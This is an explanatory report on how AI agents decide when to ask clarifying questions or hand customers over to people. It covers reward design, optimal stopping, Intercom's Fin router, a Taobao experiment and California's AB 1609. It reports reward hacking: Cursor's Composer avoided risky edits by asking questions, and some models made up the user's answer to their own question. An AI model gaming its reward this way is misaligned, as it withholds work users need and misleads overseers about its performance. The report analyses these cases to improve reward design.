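Part of this gain must have come from ordinary practice at programming, because the model also improved at budgets of 1.5 and 2.0, where the penalty for asking a question stayed at zero. The model's questions also seem to have improved. One task description was cut off before the part about what to do with a list of numbers. The untrained model asked what should happen if the list was empty, while a trained version asked what the task was and then solved it.

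The budget is a target for training and does not limit the model afterwards. A version trained with a budget of 0.25 averaged 0.42 questions per task in the final test. The budget applies to the average over all tasks, so the model can ask several questions about a badly damaged description and none about an easy one. Unlike Berant and colleagues' assistant, each trained model has one fixed budget, so a shop that wanted a different budget would need a new model.

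### Rewarding questions for what they reveal

A price discourages questions, but it doesn't tell the model which of its questions were good. If the model asks twice and then succeeds, both questions get credit, even if only one was useful. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, give each question its own reward in a method called CIGAsk. They measure how much the user's reply raises the probability that a language model assigns to the correct answer:

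information gain = ln(probability with the reply) − ln(probability without it).

Suppose a table lists a company's losses for 2018 and 2019, and the user asks for "the amount". If the model asks which year and the reply "2019" raises the probability of the correct figure from 20% to 80%, the gain is ln 4, or 1.39. The method multiplies this by 0.3, so the question scores 0.42 points. If the model instead makes a vague request for more context, the user just repeats the original question, and the request scores zero.

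A copy of the model that stays frozen throughout training calculates these probabilities. When the researchers instead used the model being trained to score its own questions, it ended up asking about only 23% of ambiguous queries, compared with 87% when they used the frozen copy.

Information gain applies only to questions the model has asked, so a second reward teaches it when to ask. The model gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous query. It loses 0.3 points for answering an ambiguous query without asking, or for asking about a clear one. Answering a clear query directly earns nothing extra. If *a* is the probability that the query is ambiguous, asking earns 0.6*a* − 0.3 on average and not asking earns −0.3*a*. This reward alone therefore favours asking whenever *a* is above one third.

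Li and colleagues tested each part of the reward with Qwen2.5-7B, on the same kind of financial questions that Berant and colleagues used. The accuracy column shows how closely the answer's wording matches that of the correct answer.

| Training reward | Asked about ambiguous queries | Asked about clear queries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |
| Without information gain | 76% | 17% | 0.74 |
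| Without the ambiguity reward | 17% | 4% | 0.74 |
| Neither | 9% | 4% | 0.68 |

The ambiguity reward causes most of the asking, while information gain makes the questions more useful. Only about 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 queries, the model would ask about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so only 39% of its questions would be about ambiguous queries. The same method worked much better on Gemma 2 9B, which asked about 81% of ambiguous queries and 3% of clear ones, so about 83% of its questions would be about ambiguous queries. A reward that works for one model may not produce the same threshold for asking in another.

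### What training with simulated helpers leaves out

In all four of these training experiments, the helper was a language model, which replies immediately, never tires of questions and usually has the right answer. A model trained with this helper learns how useful asking is under those conditions. If the shop's employees resolve only 60% of the questions they receive, asking is much less useful, but the model will keep asking at the rate it learned.

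Li and colleagues tested how much the simulated user matters by replacing GPT-4o with smaller models during training. A user based on Qwen2.5-7B gave almost the same results. With Qwen2.5-3B, the trained model asked about only 46% of ambiguous queries, and its accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.68. In a check of eight conversations, the 7B user's reply was consistent with its instructions every time, and the 3B user's only once. When asked which period it meant, for example, the 3B user gave the wrong one. Bad replies provide little information gain, so the model learned to ask less. Asking less suits that user, but the model would then ask a competent employee too rarely.

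Simulated helpers can also be stricter than people. In HiL-Bench, a question that covers two blockers gets an answer to at most one, and a broad question counts as irrelevant. A human developer might answer a broad question like "Is there anything I should know about how discounts combine?" with exactly what the agent needs. Training with a strict simulated helper teaches the agent to ask narrow questions, which are often better, but it may also teach the agent to send five messages when one would be enough.

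The researchers also started with information that a shop's log doesn't contain.

| Study | What each training task includes |
|---|---|
| Trinh and colleagues | Every blocker and its resolution |
| Berant and colleagues | The possible meanings of a question and the right answer to each |
| Rajput and Vogelstein | The undamaged description and a set of tests |
| Li and colleagues | The right answer and a label for whether the query is ambiguous |

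A shop could create similar tasks from closed cases. It could take a refund that an employee approved because of a note on file, hide the note from the agent, and give it to a simulated employee. It should also include cases with nothing hidden. HiL-Bench and the damaged programming problems have no such cases, and training only on tasks with missing information gives a model little incentive to learn when not to ask. Even then, the shop would be training the agent only on the kinds of gap its employees had already noticed.

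### Asking as a way around the reward

Models in training often find ways to earn a reward without doing what the developer wanted. This happened when Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trained its model Composer on feedback from users. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made to users' code. Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit was risky, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. The share of responses containing edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the rate.

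Suppose an edit earns 1 point if the user keeps it and loses 1 point if the user rejects it, while a question earns 0. The model then maximizes its expected score by asking whenever the chance of a rejection is above 50%, even if the answer wouldn't help. The agent trained on employees' complaints had the opposite problem, because it learned never to ask. To avoid both problems, the reward needs to subtract points for the question and also count the quality of the work that follows it.

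HiL-Bench's training reward penalizes bad questions but does not depend on whether the finished program works. An agent that uncovers all four blockers with four questions gets 2.2 points even if its program doesn't run. In the experiment, the models did solve more tasks, but a longer training run could produce an agent that asks excellent questions and neglects the code. Adding a reward for passing the tests would remove the incentive to neglect it.

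Other loopholes concern what counts as a question. Rajput and Vogelstein penalize the model for each separate piece of information it requests, because a model penalized per message could put ten questions into one message. Li and colleagues found that some models wrote a question and then made up the user's answer, or restated the query without asking anything. These failures were about twice as common without the ambiguity reward.

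### Learning from real users

Cursor's training of its Composer model shows that a company can use feedback from real users at scale. According to a summary by daily.dev, a news site for developers, Cursor turns user interactions into rewards and releases a new version of the model every five hours. In one comparison, users kept Composer's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These figures measure the whole product, so they don't show whether Composer asked better questions.

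Training with real users solves one problem with simulated helpers, since the model learns from people who are busy, vague or mistaken. But the feedback is as incomplete as the refund agent's log, because a rejected edit doesn't show whether a question would have prevented the rejection. Like the refund agent, Composer would need a record of its plan before each question and some random checks. A company that releases new versions frequently could train on the resulting labels within hours, but a badly designed reward could affect all its users just as fast.

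## Choosing the moment to interrupt in a long task

The refund agent makes each decision at a single moment, but a coding agent may work on a checkout page for hours and can ask for help at any point. A threshold worked out for a single decision doesn't account for what changes during that time. Test results show whether the work is going well, so waiting gives the agent a better idea of whether it needs help. But if it has misunderstood the discount rule, every extra step adds code that someone will have to rewrite. The developer's availability also changes, and a question is less disruptive between two tasks than in the middle of a meeting.

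### Asking now or after one more step

Mathematicians call the choice of when to end a process that keeps producing information optimal stopping. Shaikh applies it to a small model that can hand its task to a larger one partway through. Each further step costs κ, a handover costs γ, and a wrong final answer costs L. The helper is right with probability q. If the agent has *n* steps left and a chance *b* of finishing correctly, the expected costs are

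- handing over now: γ + (1 − q) × L
- finishing alone: *n* × κ + (1 − *b*) × L.

Handing over has the lower expected loss when *b* is below q − γ/L + *n* × κ/L. With no steps left, this bound equals the earlier threshold for a helper who can be wrong.

This comparison leaves out the option of doing one more step and then deciding. To include it, the developer works backwards from the end of the last step, when the agent can only submit or ask. One step earlier, the agent compares the loss from asking now with the loss from taking another step plus the average loss from the best choice afterwards. The developer repeats this comparison for each earlier step, back to the start.

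Suppose a coding agent builds a checkout page in three steps and runs a test after each. Each step costs $1, handing the page to a developer who always gets it right costs $10, and releasing a faulty page costs $100. At the start, the agent has an 80% chance of getting the page right. Each test passes 90% of the time if the finished page will be right, and 30% of the time if it won't.

| Tests so far | Chance of a correct page | Asking now | Going on | Better choice |
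|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | $10 | $7.10 | Go on |
| Pass | 92% | $10 | $5.00 | Go on |
| Fail | 36% | $10 | $11.00 | Ask |
| Pass, pass | 97% | $10 | $2.97 | Go on |
| Pass, fail | 63% | $10 | $11.00 | Ask |
| Pass, pass, pass | 99% | $10 | $0.92 | Submit |
| Pass, pass, fail | 84% | $10 | $16.28 | Ask |

Going on costs only $7.10 on average, because the agent can still ask if a test fails. A comparison that ignored this option would favour asking at the start, since finishing without ever asking costs $23 on average. The right threshold also changes during the task. The agent should go on if it has an 80% chance of being right before it starts, but ask at 84% after the last test, because no more evidence is coming. Using a fixed threshold adds little cost here, as an agent that asked whenever its chance fell below 70% would average $7.59.

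Waiting is less attractive when the developer would have to undo earlier work. If each completed step added $6 to the cost of a later handover, starting alone would cost $10.16, slightly more than asking first. Waiting is more attractive when the developer is busy. After a pass and a failure, the agent should normally ask. But if the developer is in a meeting and interrupting the meeting would cost $18, the agent should spend $1 on another step and ask when the meeting ends.

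Shaikh simulated a 40-step version in which the small model would get 60% of tasks right and the helper 90%. The simple comparison handed over 62% of tasks at the first step and got 93.4% of answers right. Working backwards got 96.0% right at a lower cost. Both results beat the helper's 90% because the simulated helper fails as often on easy tasks as on hard ones. A constant threshold tuned on the simulation did almost as well, with 95.8%.

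### The running estimate of success

These rules all need an estimate of *b* that the system updates as the agent works. Shaikh proves that, at the threshold for the simple comparison, errors in the estimate add at most

L × average gap between the estimated and true chance of success

to the expected cost. With L = $100 and an average gap of 5 percentage points, the limit is $5 per decision. A low expected calibration error does not guarantee a small gap, since even a constant score can be calibrated. Shaikh therefore recommends training the estimate to minimise the Brier score.

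Shaikh concludes that better calibration matters more than a cleverer decision rule. The simulation only partly supports this, because the two rules above used the same estimates and still differed by 2.6 points. Confident mistakes had a larger effect. When 30% of the tasks the small model would fail gave signals resembling success, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the agent asked for help less often.

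In August 2026, Shaikh added a small test with real models. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B wrote solutions to 257 short programming problems and could hand them to the 7B version. Alone, the small model solved 62.3% and the large one 80.9%. Shaikh had made three predictions in advance, and two held:

- Handing over midway beat waiting for a finished answer. With a threshold of 50%, the small model handed over 37% of problems, on average 29% of the way through, and the pair solved 74.7%. Together they wrote 2% fewer tokens than the small model would have written alone. Waiting until the small model had finished took 41% more tokens than the small model alone to reach 75%.
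- The running estimate became better at separating successes from failures as the model wrote, with its AUROC rising from 0.51 to 0.76. The model's uncertainty at any one moment was less reliable. Around the middle of a solution, it briefly pointed the wrong way.

The third prediction, that the advantage would shrink as calibration got worse, remains untested on real models. The experiment also used a constant threshold, so it provides no evidence that a changing one would do better. It counted tokens from both models equally, but the larger model's tokens cost more, so the saving in money may be smaller than the saving in tokens.

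### When an answer comes too late

An agent that needs only a missing fact has to ask before it has built too much on a guess. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly the value of an answer falls. In over 6,000 runs, the researchers tested four models on 84 task variants that each lacked a piece of information, and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the model normally needed. The agents could not ask for it themselves, so the results do not depend on their skill at asking.

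The table shows the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. A missing goal means the agent doesn't know what to produce, and a missing input means it doesn't know which data to use. The tool tasks come from the MCP-Atlas benchmark and the coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro.

| Answer arrives | Goal, tool tasks | Input, tool tasks | Goal, coding | Input, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
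| Before the start | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| At 10% | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| At 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| At 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| At 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| At 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

On tool tasks, clarification about the goal lost most of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point is usually the first action. An agent that is unsure of the goal should therefore ask before it acts. Clarification about inputs lost value more gradually, perhaps because the agent can find some of them by exploring.

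On coding tasks, even answers given 90% of the way through were better than no answer, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. On tool tasks, the result was 25% with late answers and 33% with none, but that gap amounts to about two of the 28 pairs of model and task. The simulated office tasks were so hard that timing made little difference.

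Late answers also waste work. On coding tasks, the number of actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from 0.7 when the answer came 10% of the way through to 10.4 when it came 90% of the way through. Some of those actions may have been useful exploration.

In 300 separate sessions on seven office tasks, the researchers let three models ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three are older models, and newer ones may ask sooner. An agent can't ask everything at the start, because some blockers appear only during the work.

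### Comparing a question with a later correction

Sometimes the agent can act first and let the user correct it. Suppose the coding agent is 70% sure that coupons and loyalty discounts don't combine. A question costs the developer $4, and correcting a draft costs $6. Acting first has an expected cost of 0.3 × $6 = $1.80, so the agent should write the draft. If the page goes live before anyone checks it and a mistake costs $100, the expected cost of acting first rises to $30, and the agent should ask.

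*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) automates this comparison with a method called REVOIR. A language model lists several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. For each candidate question, it simulates the user's answers, works out the best action after each one, and estimates how good the result would be. The agent asks the question when the average result, minus a penalty for the question and answer, is better than the result of acting now. If the user can respond to a finished action, the value of acting includes what the agent would learn from a correction.

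On simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions where the agent's answer ended the conversation, a version that chose what to ask by how much uncertainty it would remove was about as accurate as REVOIR. It asked more, though, because resolving an uncertainty doesn't always change the answer. When users could correct answers, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total.

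Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used simulated users. REVOIR considers only one question ahead, so it could reject two questions that are useful only together. In the cooking tasks, it also had to ask all its questions before acting, so the results don't show how well it would time a question during a task.

### What an interruption costs the helper

How much a request disrupts the helper depends on what the helper is doing, and a system can learn this from feedback too. Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, in *BusyBody* (2004), described a program that occasionally asked office workers to click "Busy" or "Not Busy". It combined the answers with records of typing, window switching, calendar entries and nearby conversation to learn when each person was busy. To get the expected cost of an interruption, the program multiplied the probability of each state by the dollar cost the user had assigned to it, then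 added the results. If a user puts the cost at $1 when busy and zero otherwise, a 70% chance of being busy gives an expected cost of $0.70. Other software could hold back messages whenever the expected cost was above a limit the user had set.

For four users, the predictions were right 70% to 87% of the time. But collecting the labels also interrupted the users. *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models* (Kapoor and Horvitz, 2008) compared ways of choosing when to ask for labels in a two-week study of 37 employees. One version prompted users at random times. Another prompted them only when the expected improvement in its predictions was worth the disturbance, and it could set aside old answers that no longer fitted.

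| | Random | Selective |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 21.4 | 4.7 |
| Accuracy after two weeks | 66% | 70% |
| Annoyance, from 1 to 10 | 7.4 | 4.9 |

The annoyance ratings also reflect extra random requests that the researchers sent everyone to test the predictions. The 66% accuracy is unimpressive. People in the random group answered "Busy" 73% of the time, so always predicting "Busy" would probably have been more accurate. A shop could start with something simpler, such as waiting until the helper finishes a task.

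Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, studied interruptions with 50 people doing short tasks such as adding numbers. Interrupting them during a task instead of between tasks increased completion times by 3% to 27%, doubled the number of errors and raised annoyance by 31% to 106%. The tasks took only about 30 seconds, so a short delay was enough to avoid most of the disruption. Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?* (2004), found a similar effect on annoyance among 16 people doing longer tasks, but no significant difference in the time they took.

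Studies of programmers have found similar results. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), developers responded to 52% of an assistant's suggestions when they were committing finished changes, but only 31% just after declining one of its edits. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) also found that the best moments were boundaries between subtasks, though messages after every completed block of code were too frequent. The assistants in both studies were offering help, and people may be more willing to respond to questions an agent needs answered.

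### A robot that learns when to ask

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) compares four rules for a robot that explores tunnels and can ask an operator for a new route.

- The fixed threshold asks when the robot has barely moved for 12 seconds or has found no new area for 10.
- The score rule asks when predicted progress alone is low and predicted progress with help is high enough.
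- The bandit, a method that learns which action pays best in each situation, considers only the immediate reward.
- The sequential policy also counts the rewards that follow later.

The researchers trained the sequential policy on 134 recorded missions. It also learned from these records to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make with help. The table gives the results with simulated operators.

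| Rule | Area explored, expert | Area per request, expert | Area explored, novice | Area per request, novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 199 m² | 8.3 m² | 190 m² | 4.7 m² |
| Score rule | 219 m² | 14.6 m² | 205 m² | 10.8 m² |
| Bandit | 224 m² | 16.8 m² | 206 m² | 13.2 m² |
| Sequential policy | 232 m² | 21.1 m² | 217 m² | 16.7 m² |

The sequential policy did best, but estimating the value of help seems to have mattered at least as much as planning ahead. Without the two extra predictions, the policy explored slightly less than the bandit with both kinds of operator.

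The training records showed only what happened after the robot got help, and it might have recovered alone. Jiang and colleagues therefore replayed 40 situations with and without help, and found that the robot explored an average of 7.7 m² more when it had help.

They also tested a real robot with 20 people, who had to check photographs while supervising it. With the sequential policy, the robot made 10.7 requests per ten-minute session instead of 17.0 with the fixed threshold, and explored 678 m² instead of 596 m². Participants reported a lower workload with the sequential policy. The test did not include the score rule or the bandit, so it shows only that the sequential policy beat the fixed threshold.

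### One question at a time or several together

An agent with several questions can send each one immediately or collect them and send them together. Suppose interrupting the developer costs $3 and answering each question costs $1. Four questions sent separately cost $16, while four in one message cost $7.

An agent should delay a question only while the expected cost of rework is less than the saving from asking it together with another question. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the agent guessed the discount rule wrong, and each further step built on the guess would cost $5 to redo. Waiting then has an expected cost of $2 per step and saves at most the $3 interruption, so the agent should wait one step for another question but not two. A question about which logo to use can wait much longer, because the agent can insert a placeholder and replace it in seconds.

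Another drawback of batching is that one answer can make other questions unnecessary. If the developer replies that the shop is getting rid of coupons, the agent didn't need to ask three more questions about them. The agent should therefore ask about the goal first, and group questions whose answers don't depend on each other.

Adamczyk and Bailey suggest giving each message a deadline and delivering it at the best moment before then. A coding agent's deadline is the point where further work would depend on the answer. Until then, the agent can work on other parts of the page and hold its question until the developer finishes a task. Before an irreversible action, such as deleting customer records, the agent has to stop and wait for approval, however long the developer takes to reply.

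## Handing customers over to people

In customer service, the helper usually takes over the whole conversation, and customers can ask for a person themselves. Intercom, which sells customer service software, has published a detailed account of the system that decides when its AI agent, Fin, should hand a customer over.

### How Fin's router works

*To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question* (Yarullin, 2025) describes a router that decides, whenever a customer writes, whether to hand the conversation to a person, offer to do so, or let the AI agent, Fin, continue. It bases the choice on the conversation so far and on guidelines written by the company that uses Fin. For example, a company might write a guideline to hand over anyone who asks about a specific order. If a customer then asks about order #12345, the router escalates at once and cites that guideline.

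Intercom first used a large language model for this job, but it was slow and offered little control over the thresholds. Smaller language models, trained on 100,000 of the large model's decisions, reached 97% accuracy. A simple classifier reached 98% on English conversations, but it could not handle guidelines, which now apply to 75% of conversations.

The final version is built on ModernBERT, an encoder, which turns text into lists of numbers instead of writing replies. Three small classifiers use these numbers:

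- One gives a probability for each of the three options.
- Another picks the reason from eight categories, such as anger or a direct request.
- The last estimates, for each guideline, the probability that it applies. It uses the average of the encoder's numbers for the words in that guideline.

Intercom trained the encoder and all three classifiers together on 4 million examples. On the evaluation set, the router chose the labelled option 97.4% of the time and the labelled reason 97%.

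In use, the router passes about 10% of cases to a large language model, mostly because they are very long or complex. It is more than 98% accurate on the other 90%. If both accuracy figures come from the same test, the router must have been wrong in more than 8% of the cases it now passes on, which is at least four times its error rate on the rest.

Intercom then ran an A/B test, which compares two versions of a system on live conversations. With the new router, Fin resolved significantly more conversations, escalation decisions came half a second sooner, and each resolution cost about 3% less. Yarullin does not say how many more conversations Fin resolved.

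### What the accuracy figure measures

The 97.4% accuracy is how often the router's decisions matched the labels, which may be wrong. For the early version, the labels were another model's decisions, so a router could score well by copying that model's mistakes. Yarullin does not explain where the labels for the 4 million examples came from, but mentions "guidance from LLMs" and compares the finished router with its "LLM teacher". On a more recent page, Fin puts the accuracy at over 98% and says it trains its models on past conversations with identifying details removed, but doesn't explain the labels either.

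These labels record whether a customer asked for a person, seemed angry or matched a guideline, all of which the router can judge before the handover. Even flawless labels would not measure whether the person who took over improved the outcome, because that depends on what happened afterwards.

As with the refund agent, a router can have high overall accuracy and still miss escalations. If only 3% of messages needed a handover or an offer of one, a router that always let Fin continue would be 97% accurate. Yarullin reports that adjusting the thresholds reduced these misses, but doesn't say by how much.

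The rise in resolutions is also hard to interpret, because a router that hands over fewer conversations leaves more for Fin to resolve. The A/B test also found more resolutions that customers had confirmed, which is better evidence that the answers helped. That measure still leaves out customers who needed a person and left without one.

A newer feature, described in Perrott's *Manage Fin AI Agent's escalation guidance and rules*, could supply better labels. A company can have Fin ask an employee for input instead of handing over the conversation. Fin shows the employee a draft reply, then sends a final version after the employee responds. The company can compare the two versions to see whether the employee's input changed anything. The company also sets a threshold for asking and a time limit, after which Fin can send its original draft.

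### A field experiment at Taobao

To find out whether handovers work, a company has to compare them with conversations that people handled from the start. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did this in August 2024 at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. The experiment covered 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. For the first two weeks, people handled every chat. For the next 17 days, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised an AI agent on standardised problems and handled all other chats themselves. The other 345 continued without the agent.

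Only 5.8% of the chats were standardised. In these, the agent followed the same written procedures as the workers. One algorithm checked for signs of frustration, and another for problems the agent could not handle. If either raised an alert, the supervising worker took over and finished the chat. Workers could also step in before any alert.

On the standardised chats, the agent shortened the average duration by about 15%, but customer ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Repeat contacts, where a customer returned with the same problem within seven days, rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. When the researchers repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day, the increase was 2.5 points and statistically significant, so the agent may have left slightly more problems unsolved.

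On all other chats, the workers with an agent were about 2% faster and received ratings 0.09 points higher. They switched away from these chats less often, probably because the agent had taken over some of their work. Across all chats, duration fell by 3%, with no clear change in ratings or repeat contacts.

The next table groups the chats the agent started by how they ended. It compares each group with similar chats that workers handled from beginning to end without an agent.

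| How the chat ended | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handover after a technical alert | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Handover after an emotional alert | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in before an alert | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Agent finished alone | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

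(The paper reports the changes in duration on a logarithmic scale and reads them directly as percentages, so it gives the last one as −64.6%. The table converts them.)

After technical alerts, workers rescued the chats, but this took extra time. After emotional alerts, the chats took 50% longer, and customers were still less satisfied and more likely to return.

Ratings fell almost as much when the agent finished alone, although those customers came back no more often than usual. Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked the agent's way of communicating. A company that treated low ratings as a sign of missed escalations would conclude that many of these chats had needed a person, but repeat contacts would point to only a few.

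The comparison between types of handover is weaker evidence than the overall results, because the researchers randomised workers, not handovers. They matched chats on the type of problem, the worker's record, and the mood and urgency of the customer's first message. But nobody can tell which customers in the comparison group would have become angry with the agent. The customers who did become angry may have had worse problems, or been harder to please whoever helped them.

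### Why help came too late for angry customers

Workers put less effort into chats they took over after an emotional alert than after a technical one. They sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0. A language model that rated their messages judged them proactive in 44% of the emotional cases and 58% of the technical ones. They also asked for less information and offered less specific solutions, though they showed about as much empathy.

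Emotional alerts tended to come late in a chat, after several failed exchanges. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers saw little chance of winning these customers back and gave up. Technical alerts and interventions that workers began on their own initiative came earlier, and workers put similar effort into both.

Other explanations are possible. Late in a chat, there may be less left to do, or the customer may already have rejected the only solution on offer. Pay may also have mattered. Workers could earn a quality bonus on ordinary chats, but the paper describes their pay for the standardised chats as depending on volume. That gave them little reason to spend longer on a difficult customer, though it can't explain the gap between the two kinds of alert on its own, since it applied to both. To separate these explanations, a company could hand a random selection of chats to a person earlier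 and see whether the results improve.

If timing and effort do matter, the value of help depends on when the agent hands a customer over and how hard the employee tries. Suppose the refund agent hands over customers only once they are angry, and an employee then improves the outcome in 3% of cases. If the agent had handed them over two messages earlier, the employee would have improved the outcome in 15%. A score trained on the late handovers would put the value of help for these customers at 0.03. With a threshold of 0.04, the agent would stop handing them over, when it should be doing so sooner. The shop would need some early handovers in its records to discover the mistake. If the cause is that employees make little effort with angry customers, the shop might gain more by changing pay or staffing than by retraining the agent.

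### How business measures move the threshold

Many companies judge a customer service agent by its deflection rate, the share of conversations that never reach a person. A target for this rate fixes the number of handovers regardless of what errors cost. In the earlier example of 1,000 refund requests, a target of 90% would allow 100 handovers. The agent would hand over all of group A and 20 requests from group B, and it would miss 36 of the 100 needed escalations, for a total cost of $4,000. Under the cost rule, the agent would hand over 400 requests, which lowers the deflection rate to 60% and the total cost to $2,200.

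Perrott's advice to companies shows how this pressure affects an agent's settings. Perrott recommends narrow guidelines for handovers, and having Fin try to avoid a handover first when it might still resolve a frustrated customer's problem. Perrott also warns that most customers accept an offer of a person even if Fin could have helped them. If so, a customer's acceptance is poor evidence that the handover was needed. Perrott tells companies to monitor the number of handovers, their share of conversations and the reasons for them. A company that monitored only these would notice unneeded handovers but overlook cases where Fin should have handed a customer over and didn't.

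Charging per resolved case adds a second incentive to avoid handovers. Intercom charges $0.99 when Fin resolves a conversation and nothing when Fin hands it over because the customer asked for a person or seemed frustrated. A resolution is "confirmed" if the customer indicates that the answer helped. It is "assumed" if the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help, and Intercom acknowledges in its guide that this includes customers who leave frustrated. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom cancels the charge.

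Suppose Fin wrongly refuses 100 refunds. In the chat, 25 customers ask for a person. Another 15 phone or email the shop later, and 60 give up. Only the first 25 cases would count as unresolved, so Intercom would charge $74.25 for 75 wrong answers, and the shop would see a 75% resolution rate. A user of Intercom's forum raised the problem of customers who come back through another channel in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026).

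A customer's silence after a chat is weak evidence that the problem was solved, even when a person handled the chat. At Taobao, customers came back about the same problem within a week after 43% of all chats, most of which people had handled. The figure may be very different at other companies, but any company could measure its own by matching customers across chat, email and phone.

An agent's seller earns nothing from a handover, so in the short run it earns more by letting the agent continue, however unlikely the agent is to succeed. Intercom's pricing also favours answering over asking, because it charges for a resolution if the customer leaves after Fin gives an answer, but not if the customer leaves after Fin asks a clarifying question. A seller that wants to protect its reputation has reason to resist these incentives, and by default Fin hands over customers who clearly ask for a person.

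The shop, as the buyer, has the opposite incentive. If it pays $0.99 for a conversation the agent finishes and $4 for one that an employee takes over, a handover costs only $3.01 more. This lowers the shop's threshold on the value of help from 4% to 3%.

Sellers can change these incentives through their prices. Since March 12, 2026, Intercom has also charged $0.99 when Fin follows a procedure that the shop designed to end in a handover. This removes Intercom's reason to avoid such handovers, but it gives the shop a reason to write the same instruction as a general escalation rule, which Intercom does not charge for. Zendesk, a competitor, no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

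The same measures can influence an agent through its training. VentureBeat reports that Intercom used reinforcement learning based on "real resolution outcomes" to train Apex 1.0, a model that writes Fin's answers. Intercom promoted the model by citing its 73.1% resolution rate, two percentage points above GPT-5.4's. The training was also meant to teach the model to recognize whether a problem is solved or the customer is still frustrated. But if the reward counted assumed resolutions as successes, the model could earn it with answers that make customers give up. A safer reward would count only confirmed resolutions and cases where the customer did not return through any channel, and would subtract points for errors found in random audits.

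### When the law requires a person

The law requires some handovers. California's AB 1609, which covers customer service chatbots, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue and protects customers who live in the state. The office of Assemblymember Zbur (2026), who wrote the law, argued that automated systems often struggle with problems that need judgment or empathy, and that customers can spend hours using them without getting help.

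Under the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), a business must let customers ask for a person during its regular business hours, on every platform it uses for customer service. Customers must be able to do this in an obvious way, such as with a common command, a menu choice or a spoken request. The business must then make a good-faith effort to do one of two things:

- connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes, or
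- give the customer a specific appointment, within one business day, to speak to a person.

A business that has nobody free can therefore book a call for the next day instead of meeting the 15-minute limit. Once a customer has reached a person, the business must also try to keep any further wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour. The 15-minute limit does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. The law exempts credit reporting agencies and hospitals' communications about care and billing.

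Commercially reasonable measures designed to achieve compliance count as a good-faith effort. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

Earlier drafts were stricter. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) shows that one version set a five-minute limit and required a complaints process for customers who could not reach a person. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) objected to that version's response times as too rigid. The final law's longer limit and appointment option partly answer the objection, but the law also dropped the complaints process, which would have given businesses a direct record of missed escalations.

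A business's duty to connect a customer to a person depends on the customer's request, however little a person would help. Suppose that when customers asked for a person, employees gave the same answer as the agent in 98% of cases. A learning system with a threshold of 0.04 would keep those customers with the agent. The law doesn't allow this, so the system has to check for a request before it applies the threshold. There is also good reason to fix such a rule in advance, because the company chooses the costs and labels from which the agent learns, and these may leave out the customer's wasted hours or count a customer who gave up as a success.

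Feedback can still improve how well the system recognises a request for a person. Fin, for example, asks customers what they want if they type "agent" and their meaning is unclear. Asking once seems compatible with the law, but it would be hard to argue that a company is acting in good faith if it repeatedly tries to keep a customer from reaching a person. Companies can also write guidelines that tell Fin never to escalate, and Damian (2026) announced in *Smarter handling of "don't escalate" routing rules* that Fin now follows these more reliably. A business covered by the law would need to exempt customers who ask for a person from any such guideline.

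A company should record compulsory handovers separately from those the agent chose. If it trained the router to treat compulsory handovers as mistakes whenever the employee changed nothing, the router could learn to ignore requests for a person. The outcomes of these handovers are still useful for estimating the value of help, because the agent would otherwise have kept some of the cases. They can't replace random checks, because customers who ask for a person may differ from those who don't.

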